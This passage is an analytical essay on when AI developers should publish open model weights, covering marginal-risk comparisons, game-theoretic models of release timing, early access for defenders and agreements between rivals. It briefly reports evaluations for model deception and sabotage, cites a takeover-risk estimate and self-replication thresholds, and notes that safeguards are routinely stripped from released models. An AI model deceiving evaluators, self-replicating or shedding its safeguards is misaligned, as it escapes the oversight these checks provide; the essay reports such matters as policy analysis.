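Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, relied more heavily on the comparison when it released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026. It based its decision mainly on whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

Thinking Machines Lab concluded in its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) that Inkling posed no risk of "material uplift" beyond what open-weight models already offered. The company had run its own tests of dangerous knowledge and practical ability, studied what the model could do after fine-tuning for harm, and given four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, checked whether the model would help with weapons and hacking, and another, Apollo Research, looked for deception and sabotage.

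The published scores make this view plausible. The open-weight GLM 5.2 beat Inkling on every reasoning, coding and agent benchmark for which the model card lists both, so an attacker could already get the more capable model.

Still, Thinking Machines Lab calls such a finding "important but not sufficient". It sensibly also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make existing dangers easier to exploit. The card gives no audio scores for any other open model, so GLM 5.2 may not be able to replace Inkling for misuse that depends on understanding speech.

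### When release beats control

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both asked whether a substitute existed. Commey's model of release decisions deals with who can obtain one and how soon.

If the developer withholds its weights, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals obtain an adequate substitute at a hazard rate of λ_S per year. Defenders spread across many organisations do so at a rate of λ_D. Commey's central values are 0.95 and 0.70, or average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If ρ is the discount rate, the share of the discounted future in which a group has the ability anyway is

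F(λ) = λ/(λ + ρ)

With ρ at 0.35, withholding the weights denies the ability to adversaries for 27 per cent of the discounted future and to defenders for 33 per cent. Withholding hinders defenders more if the people a developer fears find substitutes faster than the people it wants to protect.

That does not yet mean that the developer should publish. Let Ψ be the advantage to society of publishing the weights over keeping access under control, and Ψ(0) its value if sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute. Let K be the total harm they would do if they had the ability from the start. In the simplest version of Commey's model,

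Ψ(λ_S) = Ψ(0) + K × λ_S/(λ_S + ρ)

The faster the adversaries find substitutes, the more of K happens anyway, and the less of it counts against publishing. If θ stands for −Ψ(0)/K, publishing overtakes control when λ_S passes

λ_S* = ρ × θ/(1 − θ)

If θ is 0.6, the threshold is 0.525 per year, so publishing is better when the adversaries would otherwise need less than 1.9 years on average. If θ is 0.9, publishing is better only when they would otherwise need less than four months on average.

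A rival's release alone cannot settle whether to publish, because a threshold exists only if θ lies between 0 and 1. If casual misuse or irreversible losses are severe enough, θ is 1 or more, and control is better even if sophisticated adversaries have a substitute immediately. If the benefits of open access are large enough, θ is 0 or less, and publishing is better even if those adversaries would never find a substitute.

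Commey also compares four policies in a more complicated version, in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate damage. The comparison covers 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Publish now, with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders early access, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep access under control | 18.3% |
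| Publish now, with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Together, the two policies of immediate publication perform best in just over half of the combinations. These shares are not probabilities, because the parameters are illustrative and nobody has measured several of the most important ones. Controlled access performs best in only 7.7 per cent of the combinations with narrower input ranges, and in 32.3 per cent with wider ones.

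The share for controlled access falls from 25.3 per cent in the slowest quarter of the range for adversaries' access to substitutes to 12.9 per cent in the fastest, as this view implies. But it rises from 2.5 per cent in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse to 38.2 per cent in the highest. The number of low-skill attackers a release would equip can therefore matter more than how quickly skilled attackers could manage without it.

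### A rival that has published and a rival that may

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab compared their models with weights that anyone could already download. A company that instead compares its model with weights a rival will probably publish soon is relying on a forecast. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count their competitors' expected models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

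The worked example shows how much a forecast can justify. Publishing now is worth 4 to society, and waiting for the test is worth 22.8 if no rival interferes. Suppose that a rival publishes comparable weights during the wait with probability s, without testing them, and that they would do the same good and the same harm. The developer's own release would then change nothing. Society gets the value of an untested release one period late, which is 0.95 × 4 = 3.8. The advantage of waiting is therefore

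(1 − s) × 22.8 + s × 3.8 − 4 = 18.8 − 19s

This reaches zero only when s is about 0.99. For the developer in the previous section, which bore a fifth of the harm, waiting stopped being worthwhile when s was 0.18.

| | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | 4 |
| Wait, and no rival publishes | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| Wait, and a rival publishes first | 6.84 | 3.8 |
| Chance of a rival at which waiting stops being worthwhile | 0.18 | 0.99 |

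The developer and society lose similar amounts if a rival releases first, 15.96 and 19 respectively. Their thresholds differ widely mainly because the developer ignores 16 of the 20 in expected harm, so it gains only 2.8 by waiting even without a rival. Society gains 18.8 in the same case, so it can accept a large chance that waiting will achieve nothing.

Suppose the test takes a year and a rival will take a year on average to publish. The rival then has a 63 per cent chance of publishing first, but waiting is still worth 6.8 to society. When a developer says that waiting is pointless because others will publish soon, that may be true for the developer but not for society.

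If the rival has already published, the first developer's release can add only a share g of the original good and a share m of the original harm. Publishing now then adds 24g − 20m, while testing first adds 22.8g. The advantage of testing is 20m − 1.2g, which is positive whenever m is more than 6 per cent of g. If a second release would add a tenth of the good and a tenth of the harm, waiting is still worthwhile, though its value falls to a tenth of what it was. To justify skipping the test, a developer needs to show that its model adds very little harm compared with the good it adds, not just that the harm is small. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot determine whether a model should be released, because it does not weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits.

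A court may not accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who becomes ill after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause the illness. Each mine's operator could argue that its own conduct made no difference, yet some courts would hold all the operators liable.

### A baseline that rises with every release

If every developer compares its model with the best weights already out, each release makes the next one look less harmful. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that small marginal risks could add up until an unacceptably dangerous technology is released. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such comparisons between open releases "a slippery slope". The forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* gives the example of ten companies that each increase the risk by 1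 per cent in a month, for a total increase of about 10 per cent. If they did this every month for a year, the risk would more than triple.

The baseline of open models changes quickly. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. About a year later, Hedlin listed GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI's comparison for relying on "a moving target" and lacking external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

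Defenders of the argument can reply, in part, that a model does not raise the baseline if it is no better than existing open weights at any dangerous task. The baseline rises because developers also allow themselves to publish models that are slightly better. They could refuse to, but test scores are uncertain by several points, so they often could not tell whether a model was slightly better.

A more reliable solution is to also keep a fixed baseline, which shows how much risk has accumulated. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares a baseline without modern AI to one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. OpenAI's High level serves a similar purpose to a fixed baseline, and Wallace and colleagues themselves urge developers to consider absolute risk, in case a series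 of small steps leads to a dangerous model.

The *International AI Safety Report* also notes that better defences could keep marginal risk low while models improve. This is a good reason to invest in defences, but they help a developer only if they are in place when it publishes the weights.

### People who have no substitute

A state intelligence agency can probably find a replacement for a withheld model, but a teenager with a grudge may not know where to look. If a release is equally useful to everyone, the ability it adds for a group after t years is proportional to e^(−λt), the chance that the group would still have no substitute. With Commey's central values, this chance after one year is 39 per cent for sophisticated adversaries and 50 per cent for defenders. It is 100 per cent for a group that would never find a substitute.

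Williams and colleagues give further reasons why a rival's model may not replace the developer's. Attackers may not know that the rival's model could help them, or may find it hard to switch to it. They may also do more damage with two models than with either alone. And the argument hardly applies to accidents. If two chatbots give dangerous health advice, the second harms its own users, no matter how many people the first has harmed.

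One reply is that a developer can publish a model with default safeguards, which deter casual users even though experts can remove them. For the central case, Commey assumes that these safeguards prevent 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse. But experts can share the versions they have modified. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release, and a casual attacker only has to download one.

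This also weakens the original objection, because people strip the safeguards from rivals' models too. Once someone has posted an easy-to-use copy without safeguards, even an unskilled attacker has a substitute.

### What makes weights comparable

Benchmark scores don't show how much hardware a model needs, so two models with the same scores can differ greatly in how many people can run them. Commey reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3. The compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, while gpt-oss-120b runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes and gpt-oss-20b needs only 16. If a developer published a model as capable as Kimi K3 but as small as gpt-oss, many people who could not run Kimi K3 would gain access to that level of capability.

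Price also matters to an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts. Commey cites AISI's estimates that, at advertised prices, one long simulated cyberattack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Supporters of release can answer that people without suitable hardware can rent it or use a company that hosts the model. This helps, but it does not make the models equivalent. Kapoor and colleagues note that specialist hosting companies know which models their customers use and could work with developers to monitor misuse. Nobody can monitor misuse this way when a model runs on an attacker's own computer.

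A new release can add little harm if its safeguards are stronger than those of a model already available. On a benchmark of resistance to adversarial requests, Inkling scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was already out, scored 36 per cent. An attacker who does not know how to remove safeguards would do better with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### The first release of a dangerous ability

The first developer to publish a model with a dangerous ability has no earlier release to compare it with. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He compared this with a world in which no such open models existed and closed ones had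 good safeguards, and he stressed that the figure was very uncertain.

A developer that published such a model soon after another company's might add only a small part of that harm. But the first developer cannot excuse itself by saying that a rival would have published six months later. On Greenblatt's figure, six months of earlier access would cause about 50,000 deaths on average, even if the rival was certain to publish.

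Greenblatt thinks that open weights at this level probably do more good than harm, and he does not conclude that people should campaign against such releases. He argues that they help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do, and that both reduce the chance of an AI takeover, which he puts at roughly 30 per cent. Because his case rests on large benefits rather than small harm, it does not depend on anyone else having published first. He expects the balance to change once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times, or can copy and sustain themselves without human help.

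## The view that waiting still pays when rivals move first

People who hold a third view think a rival's approaching release can be a reason to wait, whereas the views described so far treat it only as making waiting less worthwhile. Once a rival publishes comparable weights, a developer that is still waiting can see what people do with them without having taken the risk itself. Economists call what a follower gains by watching the leader a second-mover advantage, and people who hold this view think it can be large enough to justify waiting. They add that defenders can use the time before the rival publishes, even if it is short.

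### A rival's release as a test

In the worked example, the developer could test whether its model was dangerous. Suppose instead that the test reveals nothing, because the danger emerges only when thousands of outsiders work with the weights. The model is still dangerous with probability 0.2, and the developer still bears a fifth of the harm, so publishing now is worth 20 to it. If it waits and no rival publishes, it faces the same gamble one period later, worth 0.95 × 20 = 19.

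Now suppose that a rival's release would reveal whether the developer's own model is dangerous, and that a follower with a safe model would still earn the full 30. After a rival's release, the developer would publish only if its model was safe, which is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 30 = 22.8. If s is the chance that a rival publishes during the wait, waiting is worth

19(1 − s) + 22.8s = 19 + 3.8s

This exceeds 20 when s is above about 0.26. A developer with no rivals should publish immediately, because it has nothing to learn by waiting, but a developer that thinks a rival has a one-in-three chance of releasing should wait. In the earlier version of the example, where the developer could learn the truth on its own and a follower earned only 9, a rival had the opposite effect.

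The result depends on the follower keeping nearly all of the reward.

| Reward of a follower with a safe model | Chance of a rival's release above which waiting pays |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.26 |
| 28 | 0.44 |
| 27 | 0.66 |
| 26 | Waiting never pays |
| 9 | Waiting never pays |

If a follower's reward is 9, waiting is worth 19 − 12.16s, which is less than the 20 from publishing now for every value of s. A developer that loses more than about an eighth of its reward by coming second should not wait for a rival to test the danger, at least if it bears only a fifth of the harm. If it bore all of the harm, publishing now would be worth 4, and waiting would be better once s passed 0.07, even with the same follower's reward.

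The example also assumes that any harm becomes visible before the wait ends. If only a share v of dangerous models cause visible harm by then, and safe models never cause a false alarm, waiting is worth 19 + 3.8sv when followers earn 30. Waiting is then worthwhile only if sv exceeds 0.26. If only one dangerous model in five causes visible harm in time, waiting is not worthwhile even when a rival is certain to publish. A wave of break-ins might follow the release of a hacking model within weeks, but a model that helped someone develop a biological weapon could look harmless for years.

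The rival's model must also be similar enough for its record to be informative. A harmless release is weak evidence that a more capable second model is safe, and any harm the rival's model does cause may result from a weakness that the second model lacks.

### Who benefits from the lesson

When a rival releases its model first, people learn of the model's dangers through the harm it causes. The developer that waits isn't responsible for the rival's model, so this harm matters less to it than to everyone else.

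Suppose the two models are so similar that the second release would add neither good nor harm. By the time the developer learns that its model is dangerous, the rival's release has already done the harm. Society gets an untested release one period late, worth 3.8 instead of 4, so it loses slightly from the wait even if the developer gains.

Waiting still benefits society if there is harm left to prevent. Suppose the rival's release would do half of the total good and half of the total harm, perhaps because fewer people can run its model, and the developer's release would do the other half. If the rival publishes, its untested release is worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 to society, and the developer then adds 0.95 × 12 = 11.4 by publishing only if its model is safe. The total is 13.3, compared with 4 if both models were available untested from the start. Waiting is then better for society whenever the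 chance of a rival's release is more than about 2 per cent.

This argument is strongest when a developer's release would reach many people the rival's does not, and weakest when the two models are nearly interchangeable.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

If following is better than leading, every developer wants another developer to publish first. Economists call this a war of attrition, a term from biology, where it describes two animals each waiting for the other to give up contested prey.

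In *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022) studied a war of attrition between two identical firms that can enter a new market with fluctuating profits. The leader pays K₁ to enter. The follower learns from the leader's mistakes and pays K₂, which is at most half of K₁. Once both have entered, they share the profits equally.

In this model the follower enters as soon as the leader does, so the leader never has the market to itself. Knowing this, neither firm will enter until the market's yearly profit, x, reaches twice the level at which a lone firm would enter. Even then they do not enter immediately, because each still hopes that the other will go first. Each firm enters at random, with a hazard rate of

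(x/2 − rK₁)/(K₁ − K₂)

where r is the interest rate. The numerator is what a firm loses by waiting for a year, namely its half of the profits minus the interest it saves by not yet paying to enter. The denominator is what it saves if the other firm goes first. At this rate, the cost of waiting exactly equals the expected gain, so neither firm has a reason to change its behaviour.

The delays can be very long. Dai and colleagues worked through a case with an interest rate of 4 per cent, profits that grow by 2 per cent a year on average, and a follower that pays half the leader's entry cost. A lone firm would enter when the yearly profit reached about 5 per cent of the entry cost. With two firms and a yearly profit of 10 per cent of that cost, the chance that either enters within four years is only 15 per cent. Before profits are high enough for entry, the two firms together are worth 38.5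 per cent less than a single firm would be. If they could settle in advance which would lead, the loss would be 28 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to the worked example. A developer loses 1 by waiting one period (20 minus 19) and gains 3.8 if a rival releases during that period. Two identical developers, each hoping to learn from the other, are therefore in equilibrium when each publishes with a probability of 1/3.8, or about 0.26, per period. The chance that neither publishes in the first period is then 54 per cent.

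More developers would make this worse. Each is willing to publish only if the chance that at least one other will publish is no higher than 26 per cent. With five developers, each therefore publishes with a probability of about 7 per cent per period, and the chance that nobody publishes in the first period rises to 68 per cent. A developer with many rivals cannot assume that it will soon learn from a rival's release, because the rivals may be waiting for the same thing.

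Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale reached a similar conclusion in 1994. In their model, each firm knows whether it has an opportunity to invest, but not whether other firms do, and investment is more profitable if many firms have one. Every investment is therefore good news for the firms still waiting. They found that, beyond a certain number, adding more firms does not increase the flow of information, only the number of firms that wait. If firms can react to each other very quickly, investment may collapse, because a brief period without investment convinces every firm that the opportunity is poor.

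Dai and colleagues call the delays in their model excessive, but they count only the value of the firms. When outsiders bear most of the harm from a dangerous release, developers have too little reason to be cautious. A war of attrition would make them more cautious, though without producing any information. Dai and colleagues also deliberately leave out any first-mover advantage, which a developer that publishes popular weights before its rivals probably has.

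### When waiting turns into a race

Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*, include both advantages. Two firms can each pay a cost I to enter a market that is either good or bad. They share the same estimate p of the chance that it is good, and revise it as imperfect signals arrive. As soon as one firm invests, both learn the truth. In a good market the leader earns U_L and the follower earns slightly less, U_F. In a bad market the leader loses its investment, and the follower stays out. The expected payoffs are

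- Leader: p × U_L − I
- Follower: p × (U_F − I)

Following is worth more than leading when p is below I/(U_L − U_F + I). Above that threshold, the market is so likely to be good that the follower's information is worth less than the leader's extra profit.

In a numerical example from Thijssen and colleagues, investing costs 2, and a good investment earns the leader 13.3 and the follower 13. Following is better until the firms' estimate of the probability that the investment is good reaches 0.87. They start with an estimate of 0.5, and each signal is right 70 per cent of the time. When good signals outnumber bad ones by one, the estimate is 0.70 and each firm invests with a probability of 45 per cent. When they outnumber them by two, the estimate is 0.84 and the probability of investing is 76 per cent. At three, the estimate is 0.93 and the firms race to be first. Developers could likewise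 hold back for months and then suddenly hurry because a few reassuring results had made the risk of going first look small.

Firms start racing earlier when the first-mover advantage is larger. If the follower in this example earned 9 instead of 13, leading would be worth more than following at any estimate above 0.32, so the firms would race from the beginning.

The value of letting a rival go first also depends on how much a firm can learn on its own. If signals arrive often and are usually right, even a firm that was sure of going first would wait until it knew a great deal, and the other firm would then learn little from its investment. The second-mover advantage is therefore small, and Thijssen and colleagues find that the firms race. When signals are rare or unreliable, a firm learns much more from its rival's investment, and a war of attrition is more likely. This suggests that developers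 have most to gain from watching each other where laboratory tests are poor, as with dangers that emerge only in widespread use.

Thijssen and colleagues also asked whether competition is good for society, counting both firms' profits and the benefits to consumers. They simulated 1,000 markets with poor information, in which signals were rare and right 60 to 70 per cent of the time, and another 1,000 with good information, in which signals were more frequent and right 80 to 90 per cent of the time. On average, two competing firms were better for society than a single firm when information was poor, but the single firm was better when information was good, because it took the time to use the signals. The competitors rushed and were more likely to both invest in a bad market.

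If the same holds for AI models, better safety tests make a race between developers more wasteful, because the developers skip tests they would have learned from. But Thijssen and colleagues simulated only races, not wars of attrition, in which they expected firms to invest too late. They also left out harm to people outside the market, which would make rushing into a bad market even worse.

### Waiting for fear of starting a race

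Rivals may also wait when there is nothing to learn from going second. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, considers two firms that can each start a research project. The first to make a discovery gets a patent, and the other gets nothing. The patent's value fluctuates, and discoveries come at random, so a firm that starts second may still win.

When one firm starts, the other can no longer wait safely, because the first could win the patent at any moment. If the patent is already valuable enough, the second firm starts immediately, and the first has gained little. A firm that foresees this may prefer to wait rather than provoke its rival. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away and sets off a sprint.

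In an earlier draft of the same paper, Weeds (1999) gives two numerical examples that differ only in how much the patent's value fluctuates. Each project takes five years on average to produce a discovery.

| | Volatility of 15% | Volatility of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Patent value at which a lone firm starts | 5.20 | 8.12 |
| Value at which the first of two rivals starts | 3.48 | 10.6 |
| Value at which the second starts | 5.25 | 10.6 |

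When volatility is low, the first firm starts well before a lone firm would because it fears a rival will start first. Both rivals wait longer than a lone firm would when volatility is high, and then start together. Greater uncertainty increases the value of waiting but not the advantage of starting first.

Even with high volatility, a race in which the leader starts at 4.11 and the follower at 6.48 is also an equilibrium, so each firm will rush if it expects the other to. Weeds argues that the firms would settle on waiting because both are better off that way. That is plausible for two firms that understand each other well, but less so for developers in different countries who know little about each other's plans.

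The result also requires a long gap between starting and winning. Weeds shows that as discoveries come faster, the advantage of starting first grows, until the leader starts as soon as it can break even. A developer that publishes finished weights can win users the same day, so its decision resembles the case where discoveries come quickly. Fear of provoking a rival is therefore more likely to delay an expensive new training project than the publication of a finished model.

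### How a rival cuts a head start short

On this view, selected defenders with early access to the model may also get a head start before a rival publishes. The rival's release can end that head start by giving attackers an equivalent model.

Commey derives the chance that defenders finish deploying their protection in time. Suppose they finish at a hazard rate of m per year and attackers find a substitute at a rate of h. The chance that the defenders finish in a short interval dt around time t is m × e^(−mt) × dt, and the chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is e^(−ht). Multiplying the two and adding up over a window of T years gives

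m/(m + h) × (1 − e^(−(m + h)T))

Commey's illustrative value for m is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. The table shows the result for three values of h. The middle column uses Commey's central value of 0.95, and the last column uses the value for a substitute that takes six months on average.

| Length of the window | No substitute possible | h = 0.95 | h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
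| Two weeks | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Six months | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| One year | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The developer of GLM-5.3 delayed its weights by two weeks, and in a window that short the rival makes almost no difference. Defenders usually fail because they need more than two weeks, so faster deployment would help them far more than a slower rival would. The rival matters much more in longer windows. With h at 2, extending the window from six months to a year raises the chance of success by only 5 percentage points, because a substitute has probably appeared already.

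A long window can therefore give very little protection. In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average while attackers need three months. A one-year window then succeeds with a probability of 0.11, and even an unlimited window would do no better than one in nine.

Still, a chance of 0.50 is considerable when a rival is only six months away on average. The preemption models leave this benefit out because in them the developer's delay helps nobody else. But the formula may overstate the benefit, because it treats deployment as a single event, while some organisations fix their systems in days and others never do. Commey also assumes that the fixes work and that none of the selected defenders leaks the model.

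### Landolt and colleagues' release game

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model the contest between defenders and attackers in more detail. A laboratory with a new AI model chooses how many weeks to reserve it for defenders, while attackers have only the previous model. The laboratory can also give the new model to both sides immediately or to neither.

The two sides then compete over one to three software vulnerabilities for 48 weekly rounds. A defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write working attack code, or work out the flaw from the defender's patch. Each side attempts one step per week, and its AI model determines the chance of success. Each week the attacker uses a working attack, it does damage in proportion to the share of users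 who have not yet installed the patch.

Landolt and colleagues estimated those chances, which nobody has measured directly, using a panel of five simulated experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played all five, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The panel read benchmark results and developers' reports on five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, and estimated how often each would succeed at each step. For example, it put the chance of writing attack code at 4 per cent a week with GPT-4o, 14 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26 per cent with Mythos Preview.

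Giving both sides a better model barely helped the defenders. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defenders' score rose from −13.79 to −13.22, where 1 point is a week of attacks on completely unpatched users. Attacks also became about a quarter more frequent. When defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers had only Opus 4.6, the score improved to −9.47. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two sides' abilities matters more than the level they share.

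The panel estimates that an attacker using Mythos Preview needs about 7 weeks on average to find a flaw and write an attack, while a defender with the same model needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. An attacker with only Opus 4.6 would need almost 12 weeks, which gives the defender a roughly even chance of shipping first.

Landolt and colleagues then had the laboratory weigh this benefit against a penalty for each week of delay. The best early-access period for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks with two vulnerabilities and 12 weeks with one. They repeated the one-vulnerability calculation 150 times for each new model, varying the estimates within the range of the panel's disagreement, and some early access was better than none in 80 to 95 per cent of the runs.

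The case for some early access is therefore more reliable than the figure of 168 days, which depends on a penalty for delay that Landolt and colleagues had to choose. The runs also test only disagreement within the panel. Since GPT-5.1 played every expert, the experts could all be wrong in the same direction.

Some practical evidence supports early access. Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing before any wider release. According to Landolt and colleagues, Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

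### If attackers find a substitute during the window

In Landolt and colleagues' game, attackers keep the old model until the window ends, because no rival can publish comparable weights and nobody can steal them. Commey's model adds the possibility that attackers get a substitute sooner. If substitutes appear at a rate of 2 per year, defenders have only a 40 per cent chance of keeping their lead for a whole 168-day window, and the lead lasts 110 days on average. At Commey's central rate of 0.95 per year, the figures are 65 per cent and 136 days. Once attackers have a substitute, the defenders' lead is gone, and further delay hurts the laboratory without protecting anyone.

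Commey proves that the best window length shrinks to zero as substitutes appear faster, but the proof assumes that the developer fixes the publication date in advance. Suppose the developer would accept up to two years of delay in exchange for a successful head start. With m at 2.5, the best fixed window is 7.7 months if no substitute is possible and 4.3 months if h is 2.

A developer that can change its plans does better. It can announce a window of 7.7 months and publish early if a rival releases first, provided that its own release would then add little harm. The drawbacks of delay stop when the head start ends, so a nearby rival is no reason to plan a shorter window. This works only for substitutes the developer knows about, and while a rival's release is public, a theft may go unnoticed for months.

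The flexible plan also assumes that coming second does the developer no harm beyond the delay. If h is 2 and losing first place is as bad as another six months of delay, the best window falls from 7.7 months to 4.4. If it is as bad as two years of delay, the developer should publish at once.

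## The view that rivals can be brought to wait

Most of the calculations so far assume that a developer can estimate a rival's release date but not influence it. Some people think this overlooks an important reason to wait. Rivals decide when to publish partly by looking at what other developers are doing, so publishing may speed them up and holding back may slow them down, especially if they promise to wait in return.

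### How one release brings on the next

Publishing a model's weights shows rivals that a model of that ability is possible and gives them something to build on. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that developers have made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen, the open-weight models of the Chinese company Alibaba.

A release can also change what a rival wants. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, kept its flagship closed in 2024. Its director of product, Li Zixuan, told an interviewer that DeepSeek's release of the open-weight R1 changed the minds of Zhipu's leaders. They realised that a company could become famous by publishing weights and still earn money from hosted access. DeepSeek's release therefore probably helped persuade Zhipu to publish its own weights. But Li also gave a reason that had little to do with R1, saying that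 American customers would not trust a Chinese company's hosted service.

If releases speed rivals up, the marginal risk of a release is larger than a comparison with existing models suggests. Suppose a rival would need two years on average to publish a more dangerous successor if the developer withheld its model, but only one year if the rival could start from the published weights. Publishing then brings the successor forward by a year on average, and the developer should count the harm the successor does in that year as part of the risk of the release.

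Even when a developer withholds a model's weights, rivals can still distil the model through hosted access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 post for the company that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers may publish too early even if nobody gains by being first. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in a 2016 paper on what they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides alone whether the action would do good. The action happens if just one of them thinks so, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

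Suppose several developers have each trained a model of the same ability, and publishing such a model would do more harm than good. They all want what is best for society. Each tests its own model and has a chance p, say 10 per cent, of wrongly concluding that it should publish. With n developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one publishes | Chance that a majority would vote to publish |
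|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.1% |

More developers make a harmful release more likely if each decides alone, and much less likely if they vote.

Bostrom and colleagues also considered groups that cannot hold a vote. A developer in such a group can still allow for the curse by demanding stronger evidence before it publishes. Suppose each developer's estimate of the net benefit has a normally distributed error. With five developers, the chance of a harmful release falls back to 10 per cent if each publishes only when its estimate is at least three-quarters of the error's standard deviation above zero. If publishing would instead do as much good as it does harm in this example, at least one of the five would still publish more than 99 per cent of the time.

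The calculation assumes developers make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed test, they would be wrong together, and neither a vote nor the number of developers would make much difference. It also assumes they want the same thing. In practice, the developer most likely to publish may be the one that bears the smallest share of the harm, and demanding stronger evidence would not change its mind.

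The only developer that wants to publish should still ask why nobody else has. American companies keep their best models closed largely because they sell access to them, so their restraint is weak evidence of whether the weights would be dangerous.

### When promises can hold

Developers that do gain by being first have a harder problem, because each may want to publish early even if all of them agree about the danger. In the worked example, two developers can each publish now or test first. Each bears a fifth of the harm, and a safe model earns 30 for the leader and 9 for the follower. The table shows one developer's expected payoff, assuming each is equally likely to come first if they make the same choice.

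| | The other tests first | The other publishes now |
|---|---|---|
| Test first | 14.82 | 6.84 |
| Publish now | 20 | 11.6 |

Each rival does better by publishing now, whatever the other does. But if both tested, each would get 14.82 instead of 11.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

The developers can escape it if they face the same choice with each new generation of models. Suppose each promises to test first for as long as the other does, and to publish untested models from then on if the other breaks the promise. Write w for the weight a developer gives to the next generation compared with the current one. Keeping the promise is worth 14.82/(1 − w). Breaking it is worth 20 now and 11.6 in every later generation, or 20 + 11.6w/(1 − w). Keeping it is at least as good if

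w ≥ (20 − 14.82)/(20 − 11.6) = 0.62

The required weight changes with the number of developers and with how easily they can observe each other.

| Situation | Lowest w at which the promise holds |
|---|---|
| Two developers | 0.62 |
| Five developers | 0.74 |
| Two developers, who notice a breach one generation late | 0.79 |
| Two developers, and an outsider with a 20% chance of publishing first during each wait | 0.81 |
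| The same, but the outsider's chance is above 40% | None |

The last two rows matter most for open weights. If American companies promised each other to wait, a Chinese developer that made no such promise could publish during the wait. If this is likely enough, the American companies do better by rushing than by keeping their promise, no matter how much they care about the future.

A developer cannot publish weights secretly, so its rivals will notice if it publishes before an agreed date. But they cannot easily tell whether it ran the tests it promised. An agreement about dates can therefore largely do without the outside auditors or published results that an agreement about testing needs.

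The promise also fails if a developer believes that the next model will decide the contest. Such a developer has little reason to care about later generations, so w is close to zero. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have the most reason to want such agreements, but they may also find them the hardest to keep.

A smaller first-mover advantage makes cooperation easier. If the follower earned 24 instead of 9, each developer would do better to test before releasing, whatever the other did, so neither would need a promise from the other.

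### Qi's comparison of policies

Qi also finds that promises hold more easily when the first-mover advantage is small and firms are patient. In Qi's basic version, firms announce the earliest dates on which they will release and then play the preemption game. They ignore the announcements if they are free to break them, but both can gain by promising to wait if the promises are binding. Qi gets this result by assuming that a firm cannot release before its promised date. The paper only briefly sketches how the threat of later punishment might keep a firm to its word, so the result shows the value of a binding promise but not how rivals could make one.

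Qi compares such promises with three policies a government could impose: a minimum standard of quality, a tax equal to the harm a release does, and a fixed waiting period between announcement and release. In the worked example, the leader takes 70 per cent of the market and the discount rate is 10 per cent. Social welfare is the value of the models to users minus the harm they do.

| Policy | First release | Social welfare, according to Qi |
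|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.38 | −0.59 |
| Waiting period of 0.19 | 0.38 | −1.14 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Binding promises | 2.40 | 0.70 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.71 |

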